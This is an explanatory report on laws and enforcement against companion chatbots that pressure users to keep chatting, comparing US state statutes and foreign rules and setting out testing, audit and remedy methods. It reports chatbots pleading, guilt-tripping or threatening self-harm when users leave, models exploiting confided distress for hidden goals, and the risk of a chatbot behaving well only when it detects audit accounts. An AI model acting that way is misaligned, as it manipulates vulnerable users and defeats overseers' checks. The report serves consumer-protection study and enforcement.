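In late 2025 a coalition of state attorneys general sent 13 recipients a letter warning about flattering and delusional chatbot output. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General lists smaller companies such as Chai, Luka and Nomi alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The letter imposes no penalty and settles no legal question, but it could matter in a later case because a company that received it would find it harder to argue that nobody had warned it about how its chatbot behaves. It covers what chatbots tell people who are already talking to them, so a company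 could follow all of its advice about flattery and still have a character that begs users to keep talking instead of going to bed.

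## Do laws written for companion chatbots ban the tactics themselves?

Some of these laws ban the tactics themselves, but almost always only for minors. According to JCOTS, more than 30 US states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. A few of these laws prohibit chatbots from making a 15-year-old feel guilty about logging off. Adults, like the users in the three test cases, usually get only a notice that they are talking to software.

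The table compares five of the statutes.

| Law | Disclosure that it is an AI | Break reminders | Ban on discouraging exit | Adults or minors only | Who can sue | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | At the start and every three hours | No | No | Both | Attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | No | Both, with extra duties for minors | Anyone injured by a breach | 1 January 2026 |
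| Washington's HB 2225 | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | No | Yes, in the text the House passed | Disclosure for both, ban for minors | Attorney general and injured consumers | 1 January 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | No separate notice, but the chatbot may not pose as human | No | Only through a ban on emotional appeals | Minors and users of unchecked age | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
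| California's Adam's Law | Repeated during long chats | Usage reminders and default time limits | Yes, for "breaks" | Minors, and everyone if the company doesn't check ages | Public prosecutors and harmed children | 1 July 2027 |

A disclosure law may do little to stop a chatbot from pressuring users who try to leave. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, so a Replika user might never see one. Known minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break, but the law doesn't prohibit the chatbot from begging a teenager to stay when she tries to take one. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law will not be enough in Washington or Oregon, which both restrict manipulative engagement techniques.

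### Clauses about leaving

Washington's law comes closest to describing the first test case. The version the House passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures against a list of forbidden techniques when they know that a user is a minor or direct their chatbot at minors. The list includes "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. The Senate later amended the bill, but the law firm Hunton reports that the signed act still requires measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor.

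"Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly falls under the House clause. The curiosity hook, which held people longest in the farewell experiments, does not, because a chatbot that offers "one more thing" isn't simulating distress. A separate item on Washington's list, statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", might cover the hook. But because that item requires the statement to be "designed" for this purpose, the company could argue that nobody designed the line and that the model learned it from novels.

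California's newer statute, Adam's Law, avoids that problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks", regardless of intent (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). A company could argue that going to bed is not a break, but a court would probably find that unpersuasive.

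Under Adam's Law, the wording of the notification in the third test case doesn't matter, because push notifications to children are off by default and only a parent can turn them on. The default settings also limit a child to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day. Such settings are much easier to check than a character's tone. The law also bars the chatbot from presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship, but a lonely character that only offers a photo for sale may not be doing that.

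On the face of its text, Adam's Law will leave California with no required break reminders for the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no start date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion would come six months before the new safeguards for children start on 1 July 2027.

New York took a broader approach in S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits a chatbot from making "emotional appeals" to minors at any point, whether or not they asked for them. It also prohibits a chatbot from suggesting that it experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. Although the law has no clause about ending a chat, these bans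 cover guilt-inducing goodbyes and declarations of love. They probably don't cover a curiosity hook on its own.

S9051B and Adam's Law can also protect adults indirectly. In New York, a company may offer the forbidden features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. In California, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, including the two-hour limit. Adults lose these protections once they pass an age check, so the effect may be brief on apps that continue to sell romance.

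Connecticut's SB 5, whose companion rules apply from January 2027 according to PPC Land, combines disclosure with limits on design. Where users might take the companion for a human, the company can display a permanent notice or repeat one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the law, much like Washington's, also restricts how the chatbot builds relationships with users whom the company "knows or has reason to believe" are under 18. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon's SB 1546 requires companies to stop their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Frei and Sparzynski describe Vermont's more general law as banning designs that predictably produce emotional harm or compulsive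 use. It could cover pleas to stay, but a prosecutor would have to prove that such harm was predictable, whereas Washington's House text names the tactic explicitly.

### China and Australia

China's rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft protected adults as well as minors, and dealt with leaving more directly than any of the American statutes. It required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to do so. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Even a friendly curiosity hook would breach that rule, because the chatbot could not send another message after the request. The draft also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

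The Chinese draft does not need to define manipulation, but a keyword rule could end a story when a character says "I'm leaving". A company could prevent this by asking once whether the user wants to stop.

In October 2026 Australia's House of Representatives amended a bill on online platforms' duty of care to cover chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The amendment applies only when a chatbot does both, so it may be affectionate with a child if it doesn't encourage the child to depend on it. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* adds that children may still use chatbots.

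Parliament passed the bill in November after the government made a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Companies face penalties of up to 5% of global revenue, and people harmed by a platform's design may sue. The article's account of the final law does not mention the clause on emotional intimacy.

The opposition objected that the law would allow censorship. It argued in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that protecting children must not become an excuse for "sweeping powers over lawful speech", and that the draft left too much to the communications minister. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* uses the word "Orwellian" in its headline. The opposition was objecting to the whole draft, before the chatbot clause existed,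 and its complaint is strongest where a minister can decide which news or political argument counts as harmful. A rule on whether a company's software may encourage a child to prefer it to her friends threatens debate much less. It could still restrict fiction, since a teenager's long romantic role-play might simulate intimacy and take up most of her evenings.

### What notices and reminders can do

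Most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine, but disclosure laws are meant for users who might not. Some users are mistaken, and a notification that looks like a text from a person could briefly fool almost anyone. But Frei and Sparzynski point out that disclosure duties may not apply to the conversations with the greatest emotional risk, because a user who has built her own character obviously knows that it is artificial.

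The randomised experiments on farewells suggest that a notice would not weaken the tactics much, because the curiosity and anger that kept people replying don't depend on believing the chatbot is human. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also knew they were talking to an AI, and many still chose to say goodbye to it. This evidence is indirect, because neither study compared people who saw a notice with people who did not.

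Notices may backfire even with users who aren't socially anxious. Frei and Sparzynski also cite research in which transparency made chatbots seem more relatable and less unsettling. They don't give the studies' methods or effect sizes, so this doesn't show that notices usually backfire, but it is a reason to test notices before relying on them.

They propose better notices. They suggest that companies might show reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations, and they praise a North Carolina bill that would require a companion to explain that it is a statistical model and feels no love. This would at least correct the belief that the plea "I need you" exploits. But such a reminder could also hurt most in an emotional conversation, such as when a man has just told his companion about his wife's death.

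A simpler problem with break reminders is their timing. The average Character.AI user reportedly spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, so most users would seldom see a reminder that appears after three continuous hours. Hourly reminders would reach many more people, but none of the trials on dependence or loneliness tested whether people stop when they see one. A user who does decide to stop will often say goodbye first, and the chatbot can then respond with a plea to stay.

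No American statute in the table requires the most relevant notice, a disclosure of the company's methods. A notice such as "This app prioritizes replies that people tend to answer" would give an adult information she probably doesn't have. It might make a curiosity hook easier to resist, though nobody has tested that either.

Notices still have advantages for a regulator. They cost little, they don't change the companion for users who like it as it is, and an inspector can quickly check whether an app displays one.

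### Vague bans and wanted warmth

Critics of the design bans say companies cannot tell what the laws forbid. Reason Foundation's testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), called the bill's requirements vague and asked for testable ones based on concrete product features.

Some items on the list are vague. "Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" leaves a company guessing how much praise is excessive and whose purpose counts. The clause on leaving is much clearer. It lists a few feelings that a chatbot may not simulate when a user wants to leave. A company could check its compliance with an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues. Because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect results, a single "I'll be lonely" need not be a breach.

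The objection that bans remove wanted warmth is strongest against New York's law. Its ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions" seems to cover telling a 14-year-old which of two poems it prefers. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) makes a similar point about Connecticut's law. Developers find it hard to ensure that a language model never produces a given kind of reply, so a company facing penalties may decide that excluding everyone under 18 is safer. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill partly because of this risk.

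Some advocates would go further than the legislatures did. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked Washington to protect adults too, and to treat a chatbot's use of "I" and "me" as a manipulative technique. Extending the clause on leaving to adults is reasonable, since adults also need to stop chatting and sleep, and JCOTS found documented harms among adults as well as minors. Treating "I" and "me" as manipulative would make nearly every current chatbot unlawful and remove a way of speaking that most users don't mind.

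*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over blanket bans. A narrow ban on chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would fit that preference quite well. It would leave the chatbot free to be affectionate during the rest of the conversation, and the evidence that such pleas delay people from leaving is better than the evidence for most other claims about companion chatbots.

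### Does a specific law help a general claim?

Washington's law helps a claim under general consumer law the most, because the House text declares any breach an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. If a chatbot makes a user known to be a minor feel guilty about leaving, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone was deceived or that the injury was substantial. Private plaintiffs under that act still have to show injury to their business or property.

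California's statutes help less directly. SB 243 and Adam's Law both state that their duties add to those under other laws, so a company can't defend a manipulative farewell by pointing out that it displayed every required notice. California's Unfair Competition Law normally lets people sue over a business practice that breaks another statute, but Adam's Law rules this out for violations of its own requirements. A child can sue directly under Adam's Law, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

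A law written for companion chatbots could make it harder to bring a claim on behalf of adults under general unfair-practices law. The company would argue that legislators considered these tactics, banned them for minors and deliberately left adults to protect themselves. In Washington, it could add that advocates asked for adults to be included and the House text left them out. This argument has some force, but legislators can decline to ban a tactic outright without deciding that it is always fair. The argument is weaker still in California, where the chatbot law has clauses preserving other laws.

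Compliance could also produce useful evidence. Once a company has built a version of its chatbot that lets minors in Washington end a conversation without pleading with them to stay, it can hardly tell the FTC that such a version is impossible or would ruin the product. The company would then have to explain why its chatbot still pleads with adults.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the White House tried to discourage such laws with an executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one in court or withhold some federal money, which may make a legislature hesitate.

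The order exempts child safety protections, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. This helps explain why the bans on pleading seldom cover adults. A state that extended its ban to adults would protect more people, but the exemption would shield it less from political opposition.

The FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy also puts pressure on state laws, but it would be an odd basis for challenging companion chatbot laws, because a rule that stops a chatbot from claiming to be lonely makes its answers more accurate.

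Only Congress could override the state laws as a group, and it does not appear to have done so. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, after the House had passed a package that several senators called "toothless". If the two chambers agree on a bill that overrides stricter state rules, minors in Washington or California could lose more protection than the federal law gives them. Adults would lose much less, because the states have given them little beyond a notice.

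## How could an authority prove the practice, and what could it order?

An authority needs a sample of conversations to show how often the app sends users pleas to stay. A screenshot is good evidence of what a cancellation button says because every customer sees the same button, but a chatbot's reply to "good night" varies with the user, the character, the earlier conversation and the version of the model. The same words can even get a different reply a minute later, so if the authority relies on one screenshot of a plea, the company will call it a fluke.

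The EU regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities already lets them collect evidence by making test purchases under a cover identity and testing what they buy. American investigators also pose as customers.

### Testing from outside

The authority should script its test messages before it sees any replies. The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues is a good model. The authority could add a second goodbye, to see whether the chatbot responds with another plea, and a message saying that the user is cancelling. It should also fix the number of conversations in advance, or the company will suggest that the authority kept testing until the figures looked bad.

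Each conversation needs a fresh account, or at least a fresh chat. Rauh and colleagues used factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to an individual researcher, and they recorded every session. An authority should do the same, and note the date, the app version and the character.

Short tests can miss harmful behaviour. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played companion characters while another model played the user. The share of conversations in which the character did something harmful, such as manipulating or controlling the user, averaged 9.8% in conversations of one exchange and 28.1% in conversations of seven. The simulated users had instructions to provoke the behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary users, and a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. Still, the increase is a good reason to keep some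 test accounts running for weeks.

People who don't know which app a reply came from should then label the replies, with goodbyes from a comparison product mixed in. They will agree more often if the questions are concrete. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had two people label 300 replies from customer-service chatbots. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the customer towards an option, but only 0.69 on whether it exploited something the customer had confided. Answers to "Does the reply ask the user to stay?" will therefore hold up better in court than answers to "Is the reply manipulative?"

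### What 53 out of 200 proves

In the farewell audit, Character.AI gave manipulative replies to 53 of 200 goodbyes, or 26.5%. Another 200 goodbyes would produce a somewhat different figure. With p for the observed share and n for the number of trials, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.265 ± 0.061,

or roughly 20% to 33%. If the authority repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. Even the bottom of this range is one goodbye in five, so the company could not plausibly describe the replies as rare accidents.

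The formula assumes the replies are independent, which is doubtful if many of them come from the same character. Suppose the testers used 20 characters ten times each, and replies from the same character were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2). The 200 replies would contain about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 16% to 37%. Using a different character for each trial avoids most of this problem.

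Flourish, the comparison product, produced no manipulative replies in 200 trials. Its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but even that is too low for chance to explain the gap between the two apps.

Checking whether an update has helped takes a larger sample. If Character.AI changed its model and the rate in a second run of 200 fell to 20%, the drop could easily be luck. The authority would need about 660 goodbyes in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

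The 26.5% figure is good evidence of prevalence, but only for new conversations with popular characters in the spring of 2025. It does not show whether the replies made anyone stay longer or why the app produced them. As evidence of longer stays, the authority could cite the experiment with Jessie, but the company would answer that the participants were paid strangers, not its customers.

### Records that only the company has

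Outside tests are weakest at proving motive. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models everyday questions with two possible answers, noted which answer each model preferred, and then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. The researchers also trained software to judge, from the conversation alone, whether a push came from a hidden instruction. When the instruction told the model to conceal its goal, the software scored 53% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training it on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%. That is useful for choosing whom to investigate, but it is weak evidence of what a company intended.

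An authority could still borrow part of the method. Jiang and colleagues paired each message that disclosed a vulnerability with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Half of an authority's test users could mention that they have nobody to talk to, and the other half that they have plenty of friends. If the chatbot pleaded more with the first group, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. The test might find no difference, because having nobody to talk things through with made none in the open models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

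To find out why a chatbot pleads, the authority needs the company's own records. European authorities can demand documents and data, and the FTC and state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands. They should ask for:

- the instructions that the company gave the model, with the dates of each version;
- the training targets, meaning what earned a reply a high score;
- the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions to randomly chosen users, including the versions it rejected;
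- a random sample of real conversations that contain a goodbye, with names removed.

Goodbyes would not be hard for an authority to find. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for 60 expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl", and a manual check of a random sample confirmed that the method was accurate.

The A/B tests could be the most valuable of these records. If the company compared a clingy version of its chatbot with a restrained one, the results measure the effect on real users, including those attached to the chatbot. No outside experiment on farewells has done this. A memo showing that the company chose the clingy version because people stayed longer would also be direct evidence of intent. If the company never ran such a test, the authority could ask it to give half its users a neutral goodbye for a few weeks and compare the two groups' time spent, purchases and renewals.

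### Automated tests

Researchers have also built automated tests of how language models behave towards users. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies for six dark patterns. The judges found one of these patterns, "user retention", in 77% of the relevant replies on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Despite its name, this category covers chatbots that foster a false sense of friendship, whether or not the user is leaving. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so it is presumably less common in ordinary use.

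The prompts in *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) are closer to companionship. The researchers wrote all 368 with the help of language models, to cover 31 behaviours found in Reddit users' accounts of AI companions, such as naming the chatbot or saying "I love you" to it. A single language model, Qwen-3, rates each reply low, medium or high on several traits. Some traits reinforce companionship, such as trying to keep the user talking, and others maintain boundaries, such as referring the user to other people. All four models in the study reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries.

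A court might hesitate to rely on one automated judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test with three such judges and took the most common rating. The three ratings all differed in only about 1.6% of cases.

Newer results suggest that companies can change such behaviour quickly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models against a set of rules, one of which forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. It used 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. But Claude Opus 5.5 did 16 percentage points worse than its predecessor at disclosing that it is an AI. An authority therefore can't assume that an update which improves a chatbot overall has also fixed how it responds to goodbyes.

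These tests examine the underlying model without the private instructions, character descriptions and memory that a companion app adds. A company could use a model with an excellent score and still instruct it to be clingy. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes a method closer to what a customer experiences. A software agent works through a whole procedure, records how the interface responds, and compares the record with a list of known dark patterns. The researchers used it on portals where Californians request their personal data, but it would work just as well on a companion app's cancellation process.

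### Who answers for a character that a user wrote?

On apps with a catalogue of characters, the company will blame whoever wrote the clingy ones, and its terms of service may already do so. Rauh and colleagues studied five apps and found that the terms of all five imply that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the model writes. A contract between the company and its customer can't change who counts as the trader under the Directive, so these clauses would not help the company much against an authority.

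Besides hosting the characters, Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display how popular each one is and reward users with virtual currency for creating popular ones. If possessive characters keep people talking longest, the company is rewarding possessiveness in a small way, even though it didn't write the descriptions.

An authority can check how much a character's description matters by creating a plain character, with one line of background and no mention of attachment, and sending it the same goodbyes. If the plain character pleads as often as the popular ones, the users who wrote the popular ones are not the cause. If only the possessive characters plead, the company has a fair defence where users knowingly chose one.

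Some users do not know what a character is like when they choose it. According to Chen and Hiniker, the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide did not know the book he came from, and he had seemed like a gentleman at first. A company can guard against this with a general instruction that overrides every character's description, such as one forbidding characters to threaten self-harm when a user leaves.

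Neither the Directive nor Section 5 requires an authority to prove that a company intended its chatbot to plead with users before ordering the company to stop. Intent matters more in setting penalties and under narrower rules, such as Washington's provision on statements "designed" to discourage breaks. An authority with good test results from outside the company can therefore start a case and use the company's records to decide how severe the consequences should be.

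### Possible orders

| Order | Nearest precedent | Likely way around it | Cost to users who want an expressive companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply to a goodbye | Amazon's agreement to drop a shaming button | Pleading a message earlier, or by notification afterwards | Small |
| Off switch | The Digital Services Act's option of a feed without profiling | Hiding the switch | None for those who leave the behaviour on |
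| No training on session length | None; the Commission wants a similar change from TikTok | Training on a close substitute | Uncertain, perhaps duller stories |
| Independent audits | The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states | Behaving well only during tests | None, if auditors keep chats private |
| Refunds | Epic and Amazon | Making claims tedious | None |
| Deletion of data or models | FTC settlements over misused data | Training a similar model again | Possibly the loss of the companion |

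**A neutral reply** fits the evidence best. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, contains wording an authority could adapt. It advises designers to let conversations end naturally and to ensure that the chatbot expresses no jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when the user leaves. That would rule out the pleas but not the curiosity hook, so an order should also bar new questions and offers after a clear goodbye. The chatbot could still say that it enjoyed the evening. The order could also cover notifications for the next twelve hours, so that the company couldn't send the plea that way instead.

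**An off switch** suits people who like a companion that protests when they leave. The rules behind *EUDAIMONIA* set a restrained default that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for role-play, and an order could do the same. The authority should then run its scripted goodbyes with the switch in both positions to check that the chatbot's behavior changes.

**A ban on training for session length** would address one likely cause, but it would be hard to enforce because companies could switch to many nearly equivalent measures. MiniMax, for example, moved from live tests of time spent to scores for "narrative engagement". A narrower order might work better if it let the company keep its measures but required it to remove replies to goodbyes from the training data, so that training could no longer penalize the chatbot for a gracious farewell.

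**Independent audits** only work if the company can't recognise the auditor. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and a company could similarly make its chatbot behave better with new accounts that follow a familiar script. Auditors therefore need older accounts, changing scripts and access to real logs. They also need some tests the company has never seen. Huang and colleagues keep 229 of their longer conversations unpublished for this reason.

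Goutbeek proposes independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Ratings would help people choose an app even if no authority proved a breach. He also warns that studying the harms of chatbots in clinical settings would lead to their being classified as medical devices, which discourages the research that regulators need. An audit of goodbyes should avoid this problem, since it tests the product and needs no patients.

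**Refunds** are simple in principle, but users of a free app have no payment to recover. In the US, the Supreme Court made refunds harder to get when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not obtain them through the provision it had long used. The agency must now take a slower route or negotiate a settlement, unless a company has broken a specific rule or statute, such as the 2010 law on online subscriptions. In the EU, the Directive entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

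**Deleting the model** is the harshest order. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That precedent fits a company that trained on intimate chats without permission. It fits less well if the company was entitled to use the chats and the only complaint is that the chatbot pressures users to keep talking.

How much a deletion order would hurt users depends on how the company built its system. In Chai's published method, a separate reward model chose among the replies, so an authority could order the company to delete that model and leave the characters otherwise intact. If engagement training has altered the main model, deleting it could take away the companion that users know. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who blame the platform for a change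 and believe it is reversible can get stuck in long attempts to undo it. Closure was easier when users chose the ending and it was clearly final. An authority that orders deletion should therefore require the company to give users advance notice and time to save their conversations and say goodbye.
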